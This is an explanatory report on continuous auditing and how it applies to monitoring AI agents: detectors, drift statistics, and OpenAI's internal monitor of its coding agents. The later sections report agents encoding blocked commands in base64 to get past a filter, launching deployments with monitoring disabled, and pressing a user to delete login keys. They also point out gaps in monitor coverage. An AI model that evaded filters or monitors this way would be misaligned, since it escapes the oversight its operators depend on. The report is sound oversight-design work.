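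A test of this kind compares a live setting with the approved one. Suppose a company's policy is to block payment of any invoice that exceeds the purchase order by more than 2%. The monitor reads the limit from the purchasing software every night and alerts an auditor if it finds 10%. Such a test can cover far more than a sample of payments, because every payment went through the same control if the limit stayed at 2% all year and the software applied it correctly.

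Because the monitor reads the setting only once a night, someone could raise the limit in the morning, pay an inflated invoice and restore the setting before the next reading. To catch this, the auditor needs a record of every change to the setting, including who made it. The shop would need the same record for its £100 refund limit. Checking the setting also does not detect payments that bypass the software.

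Alles and colleagues divided the audit programme into steps they could formalise, meaning write down precisely enough for software to carry out, and steps they could not. They concluded that people greatly underestimate how much of an auditor's work, including judgement, can be formalised. To save time and money, they stayed close to the audit programme Siemens had already approved, but they had to redesign parts of it to separate the two kinds of step.

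A typical instruction might be to review everyone with administrator rights and decide whether their access is appropriate. Software can list those people and compare the list with the approved one. If a new name appears, an auditor still has to decide whether that person needs the access, perhaps by talking to their manager.

Vasarhelyi acknowledges that setting up such tests costs more than starting a traditional audit, though he expected the examination to be deeper and more reliable. The tests also need upkeep. *Continuous control monitoring*, a trade article in Compact about more recent tools, says that a company that automates its tests with software robots must have specialists adjust them whenever the underlying process changes.

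### Audit code inside the system, or a monitor beside it

Auditors could also have put their code inside the system under audit. *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (Groomer and Murthy, 2018; first published in 1989) proposes embedded audit modules, sections of code built into an application that continuously record information an auditor would want. The auditor reads the results through a separate interface.

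The three designs differ in what they can see and in who can interfere with them.

| | Embedded module | Copied reports, as at AT&T | Separate read-only monitor, as at Siemens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Each transaction as the application handles it | Only the figures in the reports | Whatever the monitor has permission to read |
| Effect on performance | May slow the application | Very small | Depends on how often it reads, and how much |
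| Ability to stop a transaction | Yes, if the designers allow it | None | None |
| Who could switch it off | Whoever maintains the application | Whoever controls the job schedule | Whoever controls the monitor's access or runs the monitor |

Vasarhelyi wanted AT&T to move to embedded modules eventually, because they would let auditors trace individual transactions. He warned that they could slow the system down, and advised installing them when the company was replacing or substantially changing the software. He also mentioned a compromise in which auditors copy the record of changes that a database keeps for recovering after a failure, and test the transactions on their own machine. For a software agent, a gateway that relays and records every tool call could do a similar job from outside the agent.

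An embedded module is probably the easiest to lose without anyone noticing. A programmer might remove it by mistake in an update, and the auditor would see no exceptions, just as on a day when nothing went wrong. A separate monitor can also lose its data if someone withdraws its access, but it can report that the data has stopped arriving. AT&T's lowest level of alarm was for problems of this kind. Each day, an auditor can also plant a test transaction that breaks a rule and check that the alarm arrives.

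The people who run the monitor can effectively disable it by raising a threshold until nothing exceeds it. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, described a monitoring programme at the company Talecris, where internal audit kept control of the software "so the parameters of the tests don't get changed without our knowledge". This stops the managers under audit from changing the tests, but someone else then has to check what the internal auditors change.

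### Too many exceptions

Software that tests everything can report more exceptions than anyone has time to investigate. Alles and colleagues identified preventing "alarm floods" as a critical task in the Siemens pilot. They arranged alarms in a hierarchy and sent each one to a person with a particular role. If someone raises a payment limit and 400 invoices then go through above the approved level, a well-designed hierarchy can present the changed limit as a single problem and the invoices as its consequences. The manager responsible for the setting can receive the alarm first, and the auditor can step in if it is not resolved.

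Later researchers tried to separate exceptions by type and then rank them. Kogan, Alles, Vasarhelyi and Wu (2014), in *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Data Level Auditing System*, simulated an audit with purchasing data from a large healthcare provider. One layer of software checked for transactions that broke a fixed rule, and another for unusual patterns in the business process. They found that testing the full population could give better results, but only if auditors adapted their methods to the newly available data.

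*Exception Prioritization in the Continuous Auditing Environment* (Li, Chan and Kogan, 2016) proposed giving each exception a suspicion score based on the rules it had broken and how much confidence the auditor had in those rules. Auditors investigate the highest-scoring exceptions first, and their findings change the confidence in each rule, so a rule that mostly produces false alarms gradually counts for less.

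An auditor may also want to rank exceptions by the money at stake. An exception with a 2% chance of hiding a £50,000 error has an expected loss of £1,000. One with a 60% chance of hiding a £400 error has an expected loss of £240, so the auditor should check the less suspicious exception first. This method works reasonably well for invoices, but it would work poorly for actions whose losses are hard to price, such as an agent reading someone's password.

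If auditors investigate only the highest-ranked exceptions, they learn nothing about mistakes among the low-ranked ones, and the scores there never improve. Investigating a random sample of the low-ranked exceptions as well is a sensible remedy.

American rules now say more about what auditors must do with the items their software picks out. In June 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards to cover technology-assisted analysis of electronic information, including tests of whole populations. The changes apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so they cover most companies' 2026 accounts. They do not oblige auditors to use such analysis. But if auditors set criteria to identify items for further investigation in their tests of the accounts, they must consider whether those items:

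- contradict the evidence behind their original assessment of the risks;
- point to a risk that they had not identified;
- represent a misstatement or indicate a weakness in a control;
- otherwise call for a change in the assessment or the planned work.

An auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes must make sure it achieves each of them. For example, flagging unusual payments to decide where the risks are does not by itself test whether the payments were correct.

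The amendments also address the reliability of electronic information that a company receives from someone else, such as bank data, and passes on to the auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test either the information or the company's controls over it. These rules apply to audits of company accounts, but the same caution makes sense for the refund agent. If the shop exports the payment processor's records and hands them to the auditor, the records are a little less independent than they look.

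### Auditors who run the controls

An audit becomes harder to distinguish from management as it moves closer to a company's daily work. An auditor who tests a control once a year can readily report that it failed, but one who runs it every day would be criticising their own work. Vasarhelyi's plans for a successor to the AT&T system make this problem worse. He describes the successor as a management method, yet he wants auditors to help design the controls, set the standards and stay involved as the controls change.

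The usual reply is the IIA's division of work, in which management monitors and auditors test the monitor. This division already appears in *GTAG 3 Continuous Auditing*, an earlier edition of the IIA's guide. Alles, Tostes and colleagues add that auditors can run their own process to test the monitor continually. Besides planting violations and reviewing threshold changes, an auditor could reopen a sample of the alarms that managers had closed.

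This is a good answer where management runs the monitor. But the Siemens pilot took place inside an internal audit department, and at Talecris internal audit controlled the tests. Alles, Tostes and colleagues write that internal auditors who monitor controls face no independence issue with the firm. That seems too generous, since these auditors can still end up reviewing their own work. Such a company could ask an outside auditor, or internal auditors who did not help build the monitor, to test it. Outside auditors who build a monitor for a client must also agree with the client on who pays the large start-up costs and who owns the result.

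### Does continuous monitoring reduce losses?

The AT&T project showed that very large financial systems could be tested daily. Vasarhelyi does not say how many errors the software found or missed, or how it compared with ordinary audits of the same systems. He also co-wrote the studies of Siemens and Talecris, which means that much of the early evidence comes from someone closely involved in developing the method.

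Alles, Tostes and colleagues cite a 2006 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which half of US companies used continuous auditing techniques and 31% of the rest planned to. This evidence of adoption doesn't settle the question either, because it measures interest and depends heavily on what the companies counted as continuous auditing.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about frauds they have investigated and compares organisations that had a particular control with those that did not. In its 2024 *Report to the Nations*, organisations with proactive data monitoring and analysis had median losses about half as large as those without it, and the frauds lasted about half as long.

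Organisations that monitor their data probably also have telephone hotlines, better-trained managers and stronger internal audit, any of which could account for part of the difference in fraud losses. They may also differ from other organisations in size and in the kinds of fraud they suffer, so the difference does not establish that monitoring itself halves losses.

The ACFE's figures also cover only detected frauds. Suppose a company without monitoring discovers one fraud of £200,000. An identical company with monitoring discovers the same fraud at the same stage, plus two of £5,000 each that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The median loss is £200,000 at the first company and £5,000 at the second, even though monitoring has not prevented any loss.

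A company with many branches could get better evidence by introducing monitoring at a randomly chosen group of them first, then having the same outside team look for fraud at all of them. The team would need to search every branch equally thoroughly, since otherwise the branches without monitoring could appear to have less fraud because they had been searched less thoroughly.

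## Detecting anomalies and drift in agent logs

AT&T's software compared daily totals with expected totals. An agent's log is harder to test this way because the agent can handle the same request with different tool calls on different days, and much of the log is free text. Auditors can apply written rules to the log, compare each run with a baseline of normal runs, or have a language model read the trace. These methods look for anomalies in individual runs, so detecting drift requires separate statistics across runs.

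### Rules on single actions and sequences

A single-action rule tests one log entry at a time. For the shop's refund agent, such a rule might raise an alert if a payment exceeds £100 and the approval field is empty. A sequence rule tests the newest entry together with earlier ones, so it can total the payments on an order and catch the pair of £90 refunds that the single-action rule would miss.

Rules take almost no computing power to run, and two auditors who apply the same rule to the same log get the same answer. But a rule covers only what its writer thought of, and a writer who tries to cover everything gets too many alerts. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of rogue agents, one set of fixed patterns caught 86% of the rogue behaviour but also flagged 78% of the harmless cases, so an auditor using it would still have to read most of the log.

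### Baselines built from normal runs

To build a baseline detector, the auditor collects runs that turned out well and measures some feature of them. The detector scores each new run by how far it differs from them on that feature, and raises an alert if the score is above a chosen threshold. This method doesn't require a list of forbidden actions.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the order of tool calls. The software learns from normal traces which tools usually follow which, and cuts the traces into short units. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit normally occurs. A new trace must pass a check of its order and then of its conditions. In the paper's example, a clinic's agent refers patients to departments. If it picks a department before looking up the symptoms, the order is wrong. If it looks up foot pain and then refers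 the patient to ear, nose and throat, the order is normal but the conditions don't fit.

With the best language model tested, the software found 96% of the abnormal clinic traces, and 97% of its alerts were correct. The same language model without the baseline found 78%. In a test at a technology company, testers planted 140 anomalies in the order or conditions of tool calls, and the software found 132 of them.

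Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for failures that are harder to see, in which an agent stops before finishing the task, reports no error and ends with a fluent reply. The refund agent would fail this way if it told a customer that the money was coming but never issued the payment. They used simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a retailer, and built their baseline from 64 successful runs. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

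The best single detector scored 0.787. It measured the model's activations, the numbers inside the model when it chooses its next action. Counting the steps in each run scored 0.716, and comparing the text of the transcripts scored only 0.551. On failures with no tool error, the activation detector's score fell to 0.624. Few auditors could use this detector, because action logs rarely include activations and a company that rents a commercial model usually can't see them.

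The baseline also has to match the type of task. Failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones, while failed retail runs were slightly shorter, so an auditor who pooled the two would set a poor threshold for both. For their main results, Naagarajan and Streif chose a threshold that flags 10% of good runs. If nearly all of the refund agent's 5,000 weekly cases were good, that threshold would produce almost 500 false alarms a week.

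### Language models that read traces

A language model can compare what an agent did with what the user asked for, even when no rule covers the situation. The auditor gives the model the task, some or all of the trace, and instructions on what counts as a violation. The model returns a verdict and, in better designs, cites the log entries behind it so a person can check them.

Using a model as judge works well when the violation is visible in the trace. In StepShield's test, a model judge caught 95.4% of the rogue behaviour and flagged 5.6% of the harmless cases, far better than the fixed patterns. But the judge that Naagarajan and Streif tried classified 99% of the runs as failures, and ranking the runs by its confidence did no better than chance. Success in their test depended on the final state of a database, and a successful run could end with the same handover to a person as a failed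 one. An auditor who wants to know whether the shop's customers got their money should therefore check the payment processor's records before asking a model to judge the conversation.

Model judges are also slow. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which examines runs where an agent wrongly claims success, compares a model judge with a small statistical classifier. The judge took about four seconds per run and the classifier 1.19 milliseconds. When each could flag 10% of the runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the judge 13%, though half of the classifier's flags were wrong.

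### Letting rules choose what the model reads

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) combines rules with model review, because rules alone miss too much and having a model read every action is expensive. The system logs the agent's operations and their results, its reasoning and plans, and the data it exchanges with the outside. The agent can add to this log but cannot read or change it.

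A set of rules called the gate checks each action before the agent carries it out. If no rule matches, the action goes ahead without further review. If a rule matches, a language model receives the action, the agent's recent records, the original task and a description of the rule, and returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the system flags the agent, blocks the action and shuts the agent down.

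The gate has both kinds of rule. One of its sequence rules looks for an agent that has taken in sensitive data and is about to send something out. The researchers did not write the rules by hand. They started with a single rule that selected every action able to change something or send information out. A second language model then studied the system's mistakes on 80 practice runs and proposed new rules, along with new instructions for the model that reads the actions. The researchers kept a proposal only if it raised this score:

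score = detection rate − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × (tokens used / tokens used at the start)

Providers usually charge for a model by the token, a unit of text. After five rounds, the researchers stopped changing the rules and instructions and tested them on new tasks.

The tasks came from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of simulated office work in which colleagues, played by language models, sometimes press the agent to do something unsafe. Zhang and colleagues replayed recorded runs by four older models. They kept only the runs where an automatic check of the outcome and a model's reading of the trace agreed on whether the run was safe. This probably made the test easier by leaving out doubtful cases. The final test used 149 runs, 81 of them unsafe.

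| Method | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Model calls per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Starting rule chooses | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Refined rules choose | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

With the refined rules, the system used 69% fewer tokens and flagged 59 of the 81 unsafe runs, against 66 when the model read everything. It missed ten runs that full reading caught, but caught three that full reading missed. In five of the ten, the gate had skipped the relevant action. Two of those actions were clicks in a web browser, and the log recorded only the item's number on the page, not the button's text, so no rule could have identified what the agent clicked. In the other five, the model had read the relevant actions but rated them as less serious than they were.

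The rewritten instructions may have lowered the false-alarm rate as much as the gate did. The refined system wrongly flagged 4 of 68 safe runs, but with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. On an earlier validation set, it had wrongly flagged 8 of 33.

Fourteen of the 59 detections depended solely on the model's provider refusing to process a request because of harmful content in the traces, which the researchers counted as an alert. Without these, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%, or 64.2% for full reading. Treating a refusal as an alert is sensible in operation because someone then looks at the run, but the auditor gets no verdict or explanation. One refusal occurred because a task asked for screenshots "silently".

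The results also depend on the rule about three suspicious verdicts. If only malicious verdicts had counted, the refined system would have flagged 63.0% of the unsafe runs and full reading 61.7%. The advantage of full reading therefore seems to come largely from having more chances to collect three suspicious verdicts.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure delay in seconds, but at four seconds per call, the rough figure from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, reading everything would add about 33 seconds to a run and the refined system would add about nine. The benchmark's runs were recordings, so the system did not stop any agents. If refund cases were as long as these office tasks, the shop would use about 73 million tokens a week with the gate and 239 million without it.

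The researchers also tested both methods on two simulated multi-agent systems, one in which an outsider tried to obtain a secret key and another in which a compromised agent tried to have a data store destroyed. Both methods caught all ten attacks in each system without flagging any of the ten harmless runs, and the gate reduced token use by more than 80%. But the harmless runs did not include legitimate sensitive operations, such as an authorised deletion, which are the most likely source of false alarms at a real company.

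### When violations are rare

More than half of the runs in the main test were unsafe. At a company where almost every run is harmless, even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alerts than true ones. The share of alerts that are true, which researchers call precision, is:

precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of traces that contain a violation, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Suppose a company has 10 million traces, 100 of which contain a violation, and its detector finds 80% of them. It raises 80 true alerts however many false ones accompany them.

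| False-alarm rate | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.005% | 500 | 14% |
| 0.0008% | 80 | 50% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, reviewers would have 10,080 alerts to check, about 126 for every violation they found. At ten minutes each, this would take 1,680 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A rate of 0.005% would reduce it to less than 100 hours.

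In Zhang and colleagues' test, 59 of the refined system's 63 alerts were true. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, about one alert in five would be true if 2% of runs were unsafe, and about one in 8,000 if there were one violation in 100,000 traces.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations, including Liu and colleagues' test of TraceAegis. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They then built their own detectors and calculated how these would perform if attackers had hijacked 2% of an agent's sessions. One detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would raise 12 false alerts for every true one. Its precision of 7.6% could fall to 3.9% or rise to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions looked suspicious.

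Their detectors also did not work on other agents. None of those trained on one benchmark could rank the traces of a second one better than chance. A detector that was nearly perfect on the second benchmark had been trained on traces from that benchmark. A language model that read the actions without training on either benchmark did much better, with an AUROC of 0.930, but at a 2% attack rate about nine in ten of its alerts would have been false. A company that buys a detector should therefore ask for its results on the company's own traces.

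Even that test may be too small. By the rule of three, an auditor would need about 60,000 harmless traces with no false alerts to show that a false-alarm rate is below 0.005%, and Zhang and colleagues had 68.

A detector with poor precision can still be much more efficient than random sampling. In the example with 10,080 alerts, 0.8% of the alerts are true, whereas only 0.001% of all traces contain a violation. An auditor reading traces at random would have to read about 8 million to find 80 of the 100 violations. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for review.

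A second check can filter the alerts. If it removed 95% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the true ones, reviewers would be left with 500 false alerts and 72 true ones, or about one true alert in eight. The improvement would be smaller if both checks tended to make the same mistakes, as two language models reading the same misleading text might.

The detector in the example also missed 20 violations among the almost 10 million traces that raised no alert. A random sample of 3,000 of those traces would have about a 0.6% chance of including a missed violation, so planted test cases are a better way to learn what the detector misses.

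Planted cases are also the only way to assess a detector that has raised no alerts. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an automatic observer that checked a working agent system every morning and raised no alerts in 12 days. Precision is undefined without alerts, so the paper rightly does not report it. Daily checks could catch a failure within 24 hours, whereas people had taken between 13 hours and 60 days to notice past failures. But the 24-hour figure follows from the schedule, and the observer had not yet caught a live failure.

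### A fall in escalations that a drift index misses

Suppose the refund agent handles 5,000 cases a week. In a normal week it pays refunds in 70% of cases, refuses 26% and escalates 4% to a supervisor. After an update it pays 80%, refuses 17.5% and escalates 2.5%. Each payment may comply with the rules, so the detectors described so far may not raise an alert.

The auditor can first ask whether the fall in escalations could be chance. With a true share of 4%, the standard error of the weekly share, meaning the typical size of its random variation, is:

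√(0.04 × 0.96 / 5,000) = 0.28 percentage points

The share fell by 1.5 points, or 5.4 standard errors, in one week. A fall this large would almost never happen by chance, at least if the 4% baseline comes from a long enough period for the auditor to treat it as exact.

An auditor who read a random sample of 60 cases would expect 2.4 escalations before the change and 1.5 after it. Finding exactly two escalations would be about as likely in either week (27% before and 25% after). The auditor would need a sample of about 1,500 cases for the expected fall to reach three standard errors.

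Counting all 5,000 cases solves this problem, but the auditor can still lose the change in a summary figure. Banks often use the population stability index to check whether today's loan applicants resemble those on whose records they built their credit model. It compares the share of cases in each group now with the share in the baseline:

index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

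| Outcome | Old week | New week | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 3,500 (70%) | 4,000 (80%) | 0.013 |
| Refused | 1,300 (26%) | 875 (17.5%) | 0.034 |
| Escalated | 200 (4%) | 125 (2.5%) | 0.007 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.054 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) discusses the customary rule that an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. These limits are conventions, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, sets the upper limit at 0.2. The refund agent's index of 0.054 is well below the alert level in either version.

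The index adds up the groups without weighting them by importance. Escalations contribute only 0.007 because they were few to begin with, even though they are the cases a person decides. If the agent stopped escalating seven-eighths of the cases it used to escalate and paid them all instead, the index would reach only about 0.074, but 175 customers a week would receive payments that a supervisor would previously have considered.

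The customary limits are also the same regardless of the number of cases. Du Pisanie and colleagues report that chance variation produces smaller index values in larger samples. For 5,000 cases and three outcomes, it would push the index above roughly 0.0012 in only one week out of 20, so 0.054 is far outside the normal range. A sample of 60 has a 9% chance of containing no escalations even if nothing has changed, which would make the index infinite and therefore unusable.

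Statistical significance is also a poor basis for alerts when there are many cases. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. With samples of 100,000, a standard test finds this change significant, though hardly any banker would consider it important.

They also discuss the largest relative change in any group, which users compare with a limit they choose. For the refund agent this is the 37.5% fall in escalations, so any limit below that would trigger an alert. The measure can be too sensitive when there are many small groups. They also propose an average of effect sizes, with a limit of 0.1. The average is about 0.21 here, so the week fails this test even though it passes another. Escalations account for hardly any of the 0.21 either. The shop would do better to track escalations separately and set the limit by deciding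 how large a fall would matter.

### New cases or a changed agent

Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that no measure of this kind can explain why a population shifted. Suppose the shop receives claims for goods that arrived damaged and for goods the customer no longer wants, and the agent treats the two types as follows.

| | Paid | Refused | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods | 90% | 9% | 1% |
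| Unwanted goods | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| All claims, if half are for damage | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| All claims, if three-quarters are for damage | 80% | 17.5% | 2.5% |

If a new courier breaks more parcels and damage claims rise from half of all claims to three-quarters, the overall shares change exactly as in the example, even though the agent treats each type of claim as it did before.

An auditor can separate the two explanations by comparing escalation rates within one type of claim. If the agent still escalates 7% of claims for unwanted goods, the mix of cases explains the fall, but if it now escalates 3% of them, the agent has probably changed. The type of claim should come from the customer's form and not from the agent's label, because an agent that had begun to label unwanted goods as damaged would make its drift look like a change in what customers claim for.

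The shop can also keep a few hundred old cases and run them through the agent regularly, in a test copy that cannot move money, so that the customers are the same every time. Some answers will still differ, because a language model can answer the same question differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of two OpenAI models from 2023, in which the same version gave different answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. The auditor therefore needs to run the old cases twice before an update to learn how much variation is normal.

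Even a real change in the agent may be an improvement, since the old version may have wasted supervisors' time by escalating simple cases. To find out, someone needs to read only a sample of the cases that the old version would have escalated and the new one did not, and decide whether a supervisor should have seen them.

### Fixed baselines, rolling baselines and updates

The auditor also has to decide which period to use as the baseline. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared a fixed baseline, taken from an early period and never updated, with a rolling one that uses the most recent observations. They simulated agents that learned new facts from each other as the world changed. This legitimate learning kept triggering alarms under the fixed baseline but triggered few under the rolling one, which adjusted to it.

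A rolling baseline also adjusts to changes that the auditor would want to know about. Helm and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that after a lasting shift the alarm rate returns to normal once the baseline contains only data from after the shift. If the shop compares each week with the previous four, the sudden fall to 2.5% will raise an alarm in the first week. By the fifth week, the baseline will also be 2.5%, so if nobody has acted by then, the software will treat the lower figure as normal.

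A slow fall may never raise an alarm if each week is compared only with a rolling average of recent weeks. Suppose the refund agent's escalation rate falls by 0.1 percentage points a week, from 4% to 2.5% over 15 weeks. Each week's rate will be about 0.25 points below the average of the previous four weeks, a gap of less than one standard error. Against a fixed baseline of 4%, the gap will pass three standard errors in about the ninth week. The shop can use both baselines, the rolling one to catch sudden changes and the fixed one to show how much the agent's behavior has changed since someone last reviewed it.

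Little is known yet about how fast agents drift in practice. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable, but that figure comes from a simulation rather than the logs of working agents.

When a company replaces the model behind its agent, the old baseline no longer describes the agent. The company should compare the new agent with that baseline once, to see what the update changed, and then build a new baseline. In a pilot of *AgentEval* (2026), a tool that scores each step of an agent's work, the tool reported 23 declines in quality. Eight were genuine, 12 were borderline and three were false alarms. In one case, a team had reworded an agent's instructions more loosely. The tool reported that the agent had become worse at filling in the details for an account lookup, and the team restored the old instructions within hours.

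A provider can update a model without changing its name, so a company's log will not show the update if it records only the name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026) that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Rerunning past cases every week would give the company a chance to notice such a change.

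A new baseline also takes time to build. Naagarajan and Streif found that with only 21 successful runs to learn from, they could not distinguish the performance of their activation detector from that of one that compared text. The refund agent would handle enough cases to estimate a new escalation share within a week or two, but patterns in rare cases, such as refunds above £500, could take months to establish. Meanwhile, the shop can rely on its written rules, which do not need a baseline, and read a larger sample by hand.

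If the update made the agent worse, the fault will count as normal in a baseline built from the following weeks. Someone outside the team that made the update should check a sample of the logs from those weeks before they are accepted as the new baseline. The shop should also keep the old baseline and record who approved its replacement, as it would for a change to the £100 limit.

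## OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents

OpenAI has a language model read almost every trace that its internal coding agents produce, whereas Zhang and colleagues used rules to decide which actions a model should read because reading everything was expensive. OpenAI's researchers described the system in March 2026 in *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the user or the company intended. The agents write and run code for OpenAI's staff, so an agent that ignores its limits could damage the company's systems or its research.

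OpenAI's system is monitoring and not an audit in the IIA's terms, because OpenAI builds and uses the agents and also runs the monitor, reviews the alerts and publishes the results.

### One trace through the monitor

OpenAI's monitor found agents that had used base64 to get around controls. Base64 is an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits that a person can't read at a glance. In a hypothetical case, an employee asks an agent to repair a failing software test, and a security filter blocks a command the agent tries to run. The agent rewrites the command in base64, and the filter doesn't recognise it and lets it run. The test passes, and the employee sees only the repaired code.

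When the agent finishes, its trace goes to the monitoring model, which in March was GPT-5.4 Thinking. The model receives everything the agent saw and did, including the employee's request, each tool call and its result, and the agent's written reasoning. It can compare the blocked command with the encoded one, and it may find a sentence in the reasoning about avoiding the filter. Access to the reasoning usually helps monitors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites METR research in which this access raised the average share of harmful behaviour they caught from 52% to 80%. However, the monitor that Anthropic tried on its Mythos 5 transcript did better without the reasoning.

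The monitor rates the severity of anything suspicious. OpenAI says that the more serious cases reach human reviewers within 30 minutes, though the reviewers may take longer to decide. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that the automated review takes place within 30 minutes of the end of the conversation. If an agent works for ten hours and does something harmful in the first hour, the review could therefore come more than nine hours later.

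According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI expects that once the software raises an alert, a reviewer will either quickly dismiss it as false or pause the agent's activity within 30 minutes. In the base64 example there is no activity left to pause, so the reviewer would have to find out what the command did and ask someone to repair the filter.

Severity ratings depend partly on why the reviewer thinks the agent acted. In one of OpenAI's cases, an automated message asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began writing replies that tried to get the user to delete login keys. OpenAI thought the agent was extremely confused. It could also have been trying to stop the messages, and a reviewer who took that view would probably rate the case as more serious. An auditor would want to see OpenAI's severity scale in writing, with examples, because a count of "moderate" alerts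 is hard to interpret without it.

### What the 99.9% covers

OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of traces and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. OpenAI had not detected any real cases of agents committing sabotage, scheming against the company, or deliberately underperforming.

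A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can read. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that between 0.001% and 0.01% of the traces reached this stage, depending on whether there were 100 million traces or 10 million. Even if every moderate alert had been false, the false-alarm rate at that level would have been no more than about 0.01%, compared with 5.9% for the refined system that Zhang and colleagues tested. OpenAI seems to have avoided large numbers of false alarms, at least at the levels that people review. But a monitor that rarely raises any alarm would also produce few false ones, so the low count alone doesn't establish that OpenAI's monitor is accurate.

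The uncovered 0.1% came mainly from bespoke or local setups, which OpenAI said it was working to bring under the monitor. For every 10 million traces, about 10,000 are uncovered, ten times the number of moderate alerts. The uncovered traces are not a random sample, because an employee who builds a custom setup may also give the agent unusual permissions, and an agent trying to avoid the monitor would have a reason to move its work there. Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI report from October on agents that had launched deployments with monitoring disabled, so agents can affect the coverage.

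The 99.9% figure describes only coding traffic, and the more serious gap was elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI did not run its monitors of agents' reasoning on those evaluations. OpenAI could therefore have monitored every coding trace and still missed the attack. It later extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. Pistillo and colleagues point out that OpenAI still claims to monitor only "most" deployment settings.

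An auditor could check the coverage figure the way Zhao recommends for logs, by matching the monitored traces against OpenAI's records of computing jobs and asking about every job that has no trace.

### Agreement with employees' reports

OpenAI also reported that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported independently, as well as others nobody had reported. This is good evidence that the monitor works better than relying on employee reports. It doesn't show what share of all violations the monitor found, because nobody knows how many the monitor and the employees both missed.

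Suppose the agents committed 200 violations. Employees reported 10 of them, and the monitor flagged those 10 and 40 others. The monitor would have caught every violation that employees reported, but only 25% of all violations.

Employees also report only the violations they notice, such as a missing file or an unexpected post on a public website. The employee in the base64 example would probably report nothing, since the test passed. Violations with visible consequences are likely to be easier for the monitor to recognise too, so its record on the reported cases probably overstates how well it detects violations in general.

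The number of reports matters even if the reported violations are typical of all violations. If the monitor caught 10 out of 10, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, because a monitor with that rate would catch ten in a row about 5% of the time. If it caught 100 out of 100, the lower limit would rise to about 97%.

A harder test would use violations designed to evade the monitor. One of OpenAI's researchers, answering questions about the March post, agreed that this test was a high priority. He argued that in the near term an agent would have to reason about how to evade the monitor before doing so, and that the monitor would detect that reasoning. This argument is reasonable as long as agents plan in writing and don't disguise what they write.

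### Random checks of unflagged traces

OpenAI could estimate what its monitor misses by having people read a random sample of the traces that raised no alert. If they read 3,000 out of 10 million and found nothing wrong, the violation rate would probably be below 0.1% by the rule of three, so up to 10,000 of the traces could still contain violations.

| Unflagged traces read, all clean | Violations that could remain in 10 million | Reading time at ten minutes each |
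|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10,000 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 100 | 50,000 hours |

No sample of practical size could show that the traces contain no sabotage, but a sample of 3,000 traces is much better at finding common behaviour that the monitor wrongly treats as normal. If agents encoded blocked commands in one trace out of 200, the sample would contain about 15 examples, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing none. OpenAI could then correct the monitor's instructions and run it again over the stored traces.

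The same 3,000 readings would put a tighter limit on the number of violations in a smaller group of traces. Suppose 100,000 traces come from agents that can change the code used to train new models. If reviewers sampled 3,000 of these and found no violations, they could infer that the group contained at most about 100. Reviewers could also read some traces that the monitor had rated just below the alert level, to check whether that level is too high.

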